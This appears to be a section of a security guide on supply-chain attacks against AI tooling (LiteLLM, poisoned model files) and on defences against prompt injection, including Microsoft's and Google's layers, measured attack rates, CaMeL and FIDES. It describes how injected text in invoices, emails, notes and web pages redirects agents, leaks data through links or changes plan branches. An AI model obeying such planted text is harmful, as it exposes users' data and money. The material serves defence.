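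Most of this exposure did not come from LiteLLM. Of the 2,188 organisations whose records SOCRadar examined, 2,085 (95 per cent) had appeared in the data before 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM releases, and the other 103 first appeared that day. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out. Some of the 2,085 may also have installed LiteLLM, but the estimate covers the whole campaign and can't show how much harm the two LiteLLM versions did.

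A few organisations have confirmed harm. Mercor, an AI recruitment company, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained the intrusion. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft. An affected company therefore has to replace every credential that the machine could reach, not just delete LiteLLM.

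### LiteLLM's three causes and its changes

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three causes of the compromise. All build steps shared one environment, so a compromised step could reach secrets meant for another. The publishing credentials were long-lived and stored in that environment. The build also used whatever version of Trivy was newest.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused new releases and hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to help investigate. It found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 releases. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt system that ran tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. It also began to pin its build tools to specific versions, planned to wait before adopting new versions, moved to short-lived publishing credentials, and signed its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies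 of the software.

These changes addressed all three causes, but attackers compromised LiteLLM again seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this compromise to a master key for an internal tool, which somebody at LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The company removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but never revoked it. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account and gave full control over all its code.

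Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes more often, and any two engineers could now approve a release. On 21 October the attacker, who had stolen two engineers' tokens, pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, started a release with one token and approved it with the other. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the stricter rule anyway.

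PyPI offered the malicious version 1.107.0 for about an hour and three quarters. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

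### PyPI's advice against both attacks

After the March attack, PyPI recommended that developers who install packages use waiting periods and lock files, and that package maintainers use short-lived publishing credentials. LiteLLM added signatures. The table compares how each measure would have affected the two attacks.

| Control | March releases | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting three days before installing a new version | Would have blocked them | Would have blocked it |
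| Lock file with hashes | Would have blocked them, unless the company updated the file during the attack | The same |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have prevented the upload | Did not help, because LiteLLM's own system published the release |
| Signature checked by the user | Could have revealed an upload from outside the normal process | Did not help, because LiteLLM's own system signed the release |

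A waiting period is a setting that makes the package installer ignore any version released less than, say, three days ago. It works if somebody else discovers the problem in that time. In March, a bug in the malware helped expose it, and a less noticeable version might have gone undetected for more than three days. Waiting would also be somewhat less effective if everyone did it, although security researchers scan new PyPI packages without installing them in working systems.

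A lock file lists the exact version of every package an application uses, including indirect dependencies, with a hash of each one. The installer rejects any file whose hash differs. The version numbers alone would have kept out the March releases, because the attackers had published them under new numbers. The hashes matter in a case like Trivy's, where the attackers kept the old version labels and changed what they pointed to. PyPI therefore warns that a plain list of versions is not a lock file.

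Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image in March escaped the compromise because the image's dependencies were pinned. In October the attacker replaced the image itself, and Cornelißen reports that the tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious copies. Customers who had specified an earlier image by its hash would have been safe.

With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, the build system proves its identity each time it publishes and receives a token that soon expires. If LiteLLM had used it, its scanning step would have had no permanent PyPI password to steal. Trusted Publishing did not support CircleCI, LiteLLM's build service at the time, so LiteLLM had to move publishing to GitHub's service. The publishing step still needs a separate environment, because malware running in that step could use the token before it expired.

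None of these measures limits what malicious code can steal once it is running. A gateway must hold API keys, so a company cannot isolate it from secrets as completely as a parser. The company can still keep the gateway on a machine with no other credentials, set a spending limit on each key, and allow connections only to the model providers and the few internal services the gateway needs. A firewall with these restrictions would have blocked the March malware's attempt to send stolen data to an unfamiliar address. Restricting connections is harder on a build machine, which needs to reach GitHub. When the malware could not reach its own server, it tried to upload the stolen data to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

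### When waiting leaves a flaw open

In March LiteLLM advised users to stay on a known safe version such as 1.82.6. The following month Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, disclosed a SQL injection flaw in the part of the gateway that checks API keys. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a company still on 1.82.6, as advised in March, was running vulnerable software.

Attackers may try to exploit a flaw before the waiting period ends. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the company Sysdig saw attempts to exploit this flaw about 36 hours after the warning had spread widely. If a fix and its warning appear together, a company that waits three days to install the fix is exposed for about a day and a half after such attempts begin. If the fix comes out two days before the warning, the company can install it 24 hours after the warning, before such attempts begin.

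PyPI recommends combining the waiting period with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and letting security fixes through immediately. The common update tools Dependabot and Renovate do this by default. Somebody still has to judge whether an urgent release is genuine. A company can reduce the risk of a mistake by reading the official notice and installing only the version listed there, first on a test machine without real credentials.

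LiteLLM has since changed how it releases fixes for its most serious flaws. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) explains that attackers can now use AI agents to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw it repairs. LiteLLM therefore gives the fix to some organisations through a private channel, so that they have time to test it before anything is published. Everyone else receives the fix and the public explanation of the flaw together, and a long waiting period is most dangerous at that point.

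### Model files that run code

Pipelines also download models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, for tasks like embedding text or recognising page layout. A poisoned model may behave badly because of its training, and some model files can also run malicious code as soon as software opens them.

The risk comes mainly from pickle, Python's standard method of saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. Those instructions can call other functions, which is useful for saving complicated objects but also lets whoever made the file run commands on the machine that loads it. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, traditionally stored weights this way. Newer versions refuse most such instructions by default. In 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in older versions that allowed code to run even when users had switched on this restriction.

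In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that would have given an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded them. Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files for dangerous functions, but its scanner did not flag these two because they were damaged in a way that made the scan fail. Python would still have run the malicious instructions before reaching the damaged part. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs identified no victims and thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than an active campaign.

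Hugging Face's Safetensors is a safer format that stores only the weights and a short description of their names, sizes and number types. The file contains no instructions for the loading software to carry out, so there is no need to recognise hostile ones. This control is deterministic, but it covers only the weights file. Some models come with separate Python scripts, which a developer should leave disabled or review like any other code. Safetensors also does not protect against a backdoor from training.

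Publishers can sign model files as well as datasets, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool and format for this in April 2025. A signature does not help if the publisher is dishonest or if an attacker controls the signing system, as in LiteLLM's October release. Checking signatures is most useful when a company accepts only publishers it has already approved.

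Models also need pinning. A pipeline that always loads the newest version of a model from a hub will accept whatever the model's owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, uploads next. The company can record the exact revision and hash, and store its own copy. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the company can open the file once on an isolated machine with no keys or network connection, save the weights as safetensors, and give the pipeline only the converted copy.

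## How Microsoft and Google layer their defences

A company that pins its packages and isolates its parser can still pass a hostile instruction to the model. Microsoft and Google sell assistants that read customers' mail and files, and both have published accounts of how they defend these assistants. Microsoft published its account in July 2025. Google listed its layers of defence in June 2025 and explained in April 2026 how it keeps them up to date.

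### Marking outside text

Microsoft's first layer is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which is worded to make injections less likely to succeed. A second technique, Spotlighting, helps the model distinguish the user's request from outside text. Software alters the document before the model receives it, and the system prompt describes the alteration and includes an instruction not to obey anything in the altered text.

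Spotlighting has three modes. Delimiting places a marker before and after the document, partly randomized so that an attacker cannot predict it and include it in the text. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the document, for example between words, so that even one sentence in the middle of a long invoice is marked as coming from the document. Encoding converts the whole document to a code such as base64, a string of letters, digits and symbols that the model has to decode.

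According to Microsoft, Spotlighting's modes differ in how easy they are to build, how well they prevent injections and how much they disturb the model's task. Base64, for instance, makes a text about a third longer, and a model that decodes it imperfectly could get a digit of a bank account number wrong. The system prompt and Spotlighting are both probabilistic controls. Spotlighting's marks give the model better evidence of where text came from, but nothing forces it to use that evidence.

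### Detecting injections

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection classifier, checks outside text for injections before they can influence the answer. Microsoft trained it on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it, but it remains a probabilistic control. When it flags a text, the application has to block the request or take some other protective step, because logging the warning alone doesn't protect the user.

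The alerts can also appear in Microsoft's security monitoring software, where staff can compare them with other warnings. One flagged invoice may mean little, but twenty from the same sender during a burst of failed logins would suggest a planned attack. Microsoft's researchers also developed TaskTracker, which looks for injections in the model's internal activity instead of in the text.

### Limiting what a successful injection can do

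Microsoft expects some injections to get past these layers and tries to prevent those from harming the customer. It compares this to how operating systems handle memory errors, where extra protections make undiscovered bugs harder to exploit.

A company can limit the data Copilot uses by attaching sensitivity labels to files and setting a policy that stops Copilot from summarising files with a given label. This control is deterministic, but it doesn't protect a salary list that nobody has labelled.

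Microsoft also blocks known leak routes deterministically. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through image addresses, Microsoft blocked that route and later some untrusted links. It says it also looks for variants of each reported flaw. SearchLeak showed in 2026 that such blocks can have gaps. Some routes are hard to list. For example, an outsider who can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question about private data.

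Where neither approach is enough, Microsoft asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

### Google's layers

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks so that it would be more likely to ignore instructions in documents, according to *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Separate classifiers scan the emails and files that Gemini retrieves. If only some of them contain malicious instructions, Gemini can leave those out and answer from the rest, so an accountant asking about ten invoices could still get an answer based on nine. If all of them do, Google blocks the answer. Google also surrounds the retrieved content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. All three layers are probabilistic.

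Google's code then checks the answer. It does not display images from outside addresses, which blocks the route that EchoLeak used. It also removes links flagged by Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites. The code runs every time, but a harmful link gets through if Safe Browsing has not flagged its address, as may happen with a new site.

Gemini asks users to confirm risky actions. If a user tells it to delete everything on Saturday's calendar, it lists the events and waits for approval. When a defence blocks something, the user gets a notice with a link to an explanation.

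Google adds that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. Most of that is probably ordinary junk mail, so the figure does not show what share of prompt injections Gmail stops.

### From a new attack to an updated defence

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes four ways in which Google finds new attacks:

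- Specialist staff act as attackers, using realistic user profiles.
- Software generates attacks and revises them automatically.
- Outside researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws, and some try unreleased features at live hacking events.
- Google's staff follow social media, blogs and press reports for attacks that other people have published.

Google DeepMind (2025) explains that finding flaws by hand is too slow because models change so quickly, so it uses an automated system to attack Gemini continuously. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, these tests cover past, current and future versions of the model and include adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence.

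Google's security staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already know it, classify it by technique and harm, and assign it to a team. A program called Simula then generates variants. Google uses some of these to train its defences and keeps others back for testing. Gavish reports that this process increased the production of synthetic data by 75 per cent, but this figure measures the amount of test material, not safety. If variants of the same attack end up in both sets, a good test score may show only that the classifier recognises close variants of attacks it was trained on.

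Google's quickest response to a new attack is to change a setting in a central policy engine, which controls which tools the assistant may use and in what combinations, how it treats links, and when it asks for confirmation. Staff can also block a particular pattern of text. The block is deterministic but narrow, since an attacker can reword the text, as Måløy did after Microsoft's first fix for Copilot in Word. The block gives Google time to retrain its classifiers, rewrite the instructions for its LLM-based defences and train Gemini itself on the new attack.

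Google then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without the changed defence and compares the results, which is a sound way to measure what one layer adds. Gavish writes that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making the model less efficient at routine work, but publishes no success rates.

### Where the two programmes differ

| Purpose | Microsoft | Google | Type of control |
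|---|---|---|---|
| Help the model ignore outside instructions | System prompts, Spotlighting | Training, reminders around the content | Probabilistic |
| Detect injections | Prompt Shields | Content classifiers | Probabilistic |
| Limit data and tools | Permissions, sensitivity labels | Rules on tools and their combinations | Deterministic |
| Stop data leaving | Blocks on known image and link routes | No outside images, removal of suspicious links | Deterministic, but only for what the rule covers |
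| Involve the user | Approval of drafts and other actions | Confirmation of risky actions | Code can guarantee the question but not a sensible answer |

The sources differ on the last row, user confirmation, which Gavish lists as a deterministic defence and Microsoft leaves unclassified. Code can prevent calendar events from being deleted until somebody clicks a button, but it cannot ensure that the person has read the list of events, so the protection as a whole is closer to probabilistic.

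Microsoft's account is more useful for deciding what should happen when a layer fails, and Google's is more useful for deciding how to keep defences current. Google keeps its catalogue of attacks internal, whereas Microsoft ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 participants tried to defeat a set of defences. It then released the prompts they submitted, more than 370,000 in total. Other developers can test their classifiers on these prompts, but attackers can also study them.

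### Measured resistance of 2026 models

Neither company's account gives a success rate for attacks on its finished product. The most detailed public figures come from system cards, the reports that AI developers publish with new models. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude models, as reported by VentureBeat and by The Decoder in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

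| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after one attempt; after 200, 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser agent | 31.5% per attempt without added safeguards, 0.5% with them |
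| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent | None in 129 scenarios |

The tests differ, so only the two results on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark can be compared directly. They show a clear improvement within a few months. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

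The setting can affect security as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which did poorly when operating a screen, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. A company that uses a model to read invoices therefore cannot rely on a score from a browser test.

With Opus 4.8, added safeguards reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent. With Opus 4.6, where the attacker could try 200 times, they reduced the success rate by only about a quarter. The models and tasks differed, but the comparison shows why a buyer should ask how many attempts a figure covers.

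Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample, Opus 5's perfect score of zero would be compatible with weaknesses in about 2 per cent of all scenarios. The model also did much worse in Edelman and colleagues' test, which used no filters.

OpenAI published a system card for its models *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. A Chinese news report on it, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍, 2026), gives robustness scores against indirect injection of 97.13 per cent for Sol and 95.80 per cent for Luna. OpenAI tested the models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker also used in their training. A model may do better against an attacker it has trained with than against an unfamiliar one. The test is still more demanding than the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 in April. According to VentureBeat, the April test covered only known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside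 services.

Other testers still find attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, just as developers have an interest in high scores.

All such figures depend on how hard the attacker tries. Defences often do much worse against attackers who study them and adapt, and researchers have defeated some that had stopped every attack in earlier tests. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures protection only against those attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

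### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers miss 10, 20 and 25 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, meaning that getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the next, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

An attacker who can try repeatedly has much better odds. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Two hundred attempts is realistic, since participants in Microsoft's contest submitted about 460 prompts each on average.

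The layers may also share a weakness. If every text that gets past the best layer also gets past the other two, the joint miss rate is 10 per cent, 20 times what it would be if the layers missed attacks independently, and the two weaker layers add no protection. This could happen if all three are classifiers trained on similar examples, even if they come from different vendors, or if the injected text reads like an ordinary business request.

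Repeated attempts are not fully independent either. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If each new attempt had the same chance, at least one would succeed 38 per cent of the time in 10 attempts and more than 99 per cent of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. Some targets probably resist nearly every attempt while others fail quickly, so it is better to measure the success rate over repeated attempts than to calculate it from the rate for a single attempt.

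Monitoring can reduce the number of attempts. If the operator in the first example blocked a sender after ten tries, that sender's chance of success would be about 5 per cent instead of 63. This works only if the layers record what they stop and somebody acts on those records. Even then, an attacker can return under another name.

### A test of three layers

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests every combination of three layers on a customer-service chatbot. The first layer filters the user's question. The second labels each part of the prompt by source and scans retrieved passages for known kinds of injection. The third checks the answer for signs that an attack has worked. The researchers used 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, and averaged the results across GPT-4o and two small open models.

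| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Question filter | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels and passage scanner | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Question filter, labels and scanner | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Question filter and answer check | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Labels, scanner and answer check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |

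Used alone, the three layers let through 62, 73 and 54 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded without them. If the layers worked independently, all three together would let through about 24 per cent, for an attack success rate of 17.3 per cent. The measured rate was lower, at 11.3 per cent, probably because the first layer checks only questions and the scanner checks only documents, so each can catch attacks that never reach the other. Layers at different points in a pipeline can therefore block more attacks than several similar classifiers at one point.

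The defences should help a document pipeline less than they did in this test. In 184 of the 284 attacks, the hostile text was in the user's question. When the accountant asks about the timber supplier, the question is honest and the attack is in the invoice, so the question filter would contribute little. The 22.4 per cent rate for the other two layers is probably a closer guide. The test also used old models and attacks that were fixed in advance.

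The reported false-alarm rate for the full system is doubtful. Later layers cannot unblock a harmless question that the first layer has blocked, so three layers should not block fewer harmless questions than one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the second layer reduces false alarms by keeping injections away from the third, but they counted false alarms only on questions that contained no injection. The true rate is probably at least the 7.4 per cent they measured for two of the layers.

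Of the 32 attacks that defeated all three layers, 12 used wording that the question filter did not recognise. Another 8 were mild suggestions in retrieved documents, which the scanner missed because it looked for explicit commands.

### The case for imperfect layers and the case against

Google argues that its layers make attacks harder and more expensive, and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect or need more resources. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where they exist, but points out that they cannot cover everything in a system built on a probabilistic model.

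Layered defences also help against large volumes of attacks. If criminals sent a company 10,000 hostile emails in a year, layers that together missed 0.5 per cent would let 50 through, while a single layer that missed 10 per cent would let 1,000 through. Staff could realistically investigate 50 cases. Many attackers send the same text to thousands of companies and will not spend days adapting it to one.

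Critics such as Willison are more concerned about attackers who keep trying, because even an attack that rarely works is likely to succeed after enough attempts. A low average miss rate is also inadequate if a single success could expose a planned acquisition or send a large payment to a thief.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different risks. Probabilistic layers help against bulk attacks and where mistakes are easy to correct. If a company could not accept a loss even once, it also needs a deterministic limit, such as payment software that rejects unapproved accounts or a design that prevents document text from determining which actions the system takes.

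### False alarms, delay and approval fatigue

Adding layers reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Suppose three classifiers wrongly flag 1, 2 and 2 per cent of harmless documents, and the pipeline blocks anything that one of them flags. If their mistakes are independent, the pipeline blocks 4.9 per cent of harmless documents (1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98). A company that processes 10,000 harmless documents a day would have to review about 490 or do without them. Staff who regularly lose legitimate invoices may ask for a looser setting, which lets more attacks through.

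The delay is usually smaller. The three layers that Ahmed and colleagues tested added a median of 61 milliseconds, and at most 97 milliseconds for 95 per cent of requests, while the model typically took 300 to 2,000 milliseconds. They measured one request at a time on a powerful graphics card, so a busy service with weaker hardware could be slower. Checking requests with another large language model would also take longer than using the small classifiers in this test.

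Confirming actions takes time and attention. Suppose an assistant asks a clerk for approval 60 times a day, and one request a year comes from an attacker. Over 250 working days, the clerk would see about 15,000 harmless requests for every hostile one, and would soon learn to click without reading. This is called approval fatigue, and adding more confirmations makes it worse.

A company can require confirmation only for actions that are rare, costly or hard to undo, such as changing a supplier's bank account. Ordinary code should generate the confirmation request from the pending action, because a misled model could describe a fraudulent change as routine. For the timber supplier, the screen could show the old and new account numbers side by side, with the source of the new one.

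## Designs that keep document text from choosing actions

Microsoft's and Google's classifiers and confirmation requests protect a model that reads a document and then decides what to do. A stricter approach fixes the possible actions before any model reads the document. A successful injection can then change what the assistant writes, but it cannot add a step such as sending an email. The main example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

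### Willison's two models

CaMeL builds on a design proposed by Willison (2023) in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which divides the assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller carries out the actions and stores each result under a label.

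Suppose an accountant asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and reports only that it is stored as item 1. The privileged model then requests a summary of item 1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as item 2 and displays it to the accountant. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it cannot delete anything.

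Willison made one exception for answers chosen from a fixed list of categories, such as "invoice" or "complaint", because the controller can check that the quarantined model's answer is on the list before passing it on. He still called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let outside text through to the privileged model.

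*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a further weakness that the DeepMind researchers found. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. An attacker who can plant text in those notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there. The attacker does not need to add a step, because the plan already includes sending the document to whatever address the quarantined model finds in the notes.

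### An invoice in CaMeL

CaMeL addresses this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record its source and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as an ordinary Python function.

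Suppose the accountant asks the assistant to pay the timber supplier's latest invoice, and the company has written a policy for payments.

1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It writes the whole plan without seeing the invoice.
2. The interpreter fetches the supplier's entry from the approved supplier record and tags it as trusted. It then fetches the invoice from the mailbox and tags it as outside text.
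3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and fills in a form with the invoice number, amount, due date and account number. Code rejects the form if the amount is not a number or the due date is not a date. All four values inherit the outside tag.
4. The interpreter compares the account number on the form with the one in the supplier's entry. If they match, the plan uses the copy from the entry.
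5. Before creating the payment, the interpreter runs the payment policy, which accepts an account number only if it came from the approved record. If the number came only from the invoice, the interpreter refuses the payment and alerts the accountant.

An injected instruction to email the company's price list fails at the third step because the model that reads it has no tools and the plan doesn't include sending an email. A forged account number passes the third step because it has the right format, but it fails at the fifth. Stopping these attacks doesn't require recognising the text as an attack.

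If the policy accepted any account on the approved list, another of the company's suppliers could plant its own account number and receive the money for the timber. The policy therefore has to check the account number against the entry for the supplier that the accountant named. It also blocks payment when the timber supplier changes banks, until somebody confirms the change and updates the record.

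The separation can also help with privacy. Willison notes that the company providing the planning model never receives the documents. The quarantined model's task is easier, so the model can be smaller and may run on the user's own computer.

### What the guarantee covers and assumes

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish control-flow protection from data-flow protection. Control-flow protection fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Separating the two models provides this, because the planner never receives outside text. Data-flow protection concerns the values that pass through the plan, such as Bob's address. CaMeL provides this only through its policies, so it blocks a harmful value only if somebody has written a rule against it.

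The guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy. If an accountant pastes a stranger's email into the request, the planner reads the stranger's text as part of it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose screening requests for suspicious wording, which would add a probabilistic control in front of a deterministic one. The guarantee also depends on the company tagging its sources correctly and keeping false entries out of its approved records. The DeepMind researchers write that prompt injection is "not fully solved" and list burdens that remain, especially approval fatigue and the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

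The interpreter must also track origins without gaps, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies cases where CaMeL's interpreter does not. Suppose a plan sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the invoice mentions a deadline. If it doesn't, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted tag, although the invoice determined the outcome. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a related case with private data, where a plan sends out a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. The recipient learns the answer even though neither digit has a private tag.

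### Tests of CaMeL

Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging software, with attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67 per cent.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. One of them had also worked on CaMeL. The team ran 949 attacks per model in each set-up with the security policies switched off, so the results show the effect of separating the planner from outside text. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

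| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. The first agent put text from a web page or database into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner then treated that text as a user's request. The researchers' version, multi-CaMeL, sends outside values through a separate channel that the second planner cannot read. A company that connects an invoice-reading agent to a payment agent would need a similar channel, even if each agent were secure by itself.

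GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test could not measure any benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed, since adaptive attackers in a large competition found weaknesses in every leading model it covered.

The researchers also tested the designs on 112 tasks from another benchmark, about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had fixed its plan before seeing the data and could not add a step that turned out to be necessary. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code for results it never sees.

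Other tests in 2026 found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo against its own defence. With CaMeL, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks were completed. With the competing defence, four attacks succeeded and 59 tasks were completed. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on newly generated cases succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, which completed 27.5 per cent of the tasks. With a filter that uses a language model to remove injected instructions, 7.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, but 90 per cent of the tasks were completed. Some of this variation probably reflects how well each team adapted CaMeL to its tools and models.

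The worst result comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way, for instance because a shop's website asks it to log in first or a service emails it a one-time code. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of four models. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53 per cent of the tasks and carried out 38 per cent of the attacks. Li and colleagues point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo need this kind of replanning, so that benchmark makes rigid plans look more practical than they are. However, every task in AgentDyn needs replanning, so it may understate how well rigid plans work for routine jobs such as paying a monthly invoice, where the steps stay much the same.

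A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing alternative branches in advance. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo, and the agents retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. But attackers could influence which branch the agent followed. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could make the screen-reading model report a notice to close, and the agent would then click on the advertisement because the plan already contained a step for closing such notices. A policy helps little here, because a click at certain coordinates may be harmless on one page and dangerous on another.

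### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES uses a more flexible planner, which chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan first (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Each value has one tag for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

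The planner receives trusted results directly, while the software replaces untrusted ones with labels. The planner can open a hidden value if necessary, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and a policy can block consequential actions such as payments from then on. Alternatively, a quarantined model can answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. The policy may permit an action based on that answer because an attacker can influence only one bit. An attacker could still do harm by changing that bit, for example if the question is whether an invoice matches an order.

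On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. The zero is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company has to tag its data without knowing where an attack will appear. The count also leaves out attacks that changed only the wording of an answer.

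The ordinary agent completed 98.8 per cent of the banking tasks, while FIDES with its policies completed 52.5 per cent. Costa and colleagues regard most of the failures they examined as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A stronger reasoning model, o1, completed more tasks than GPT-4o but was still subject to this restriction.

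### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL and FIDES need special software. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict an agent, several of which are simpler than those two systems. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

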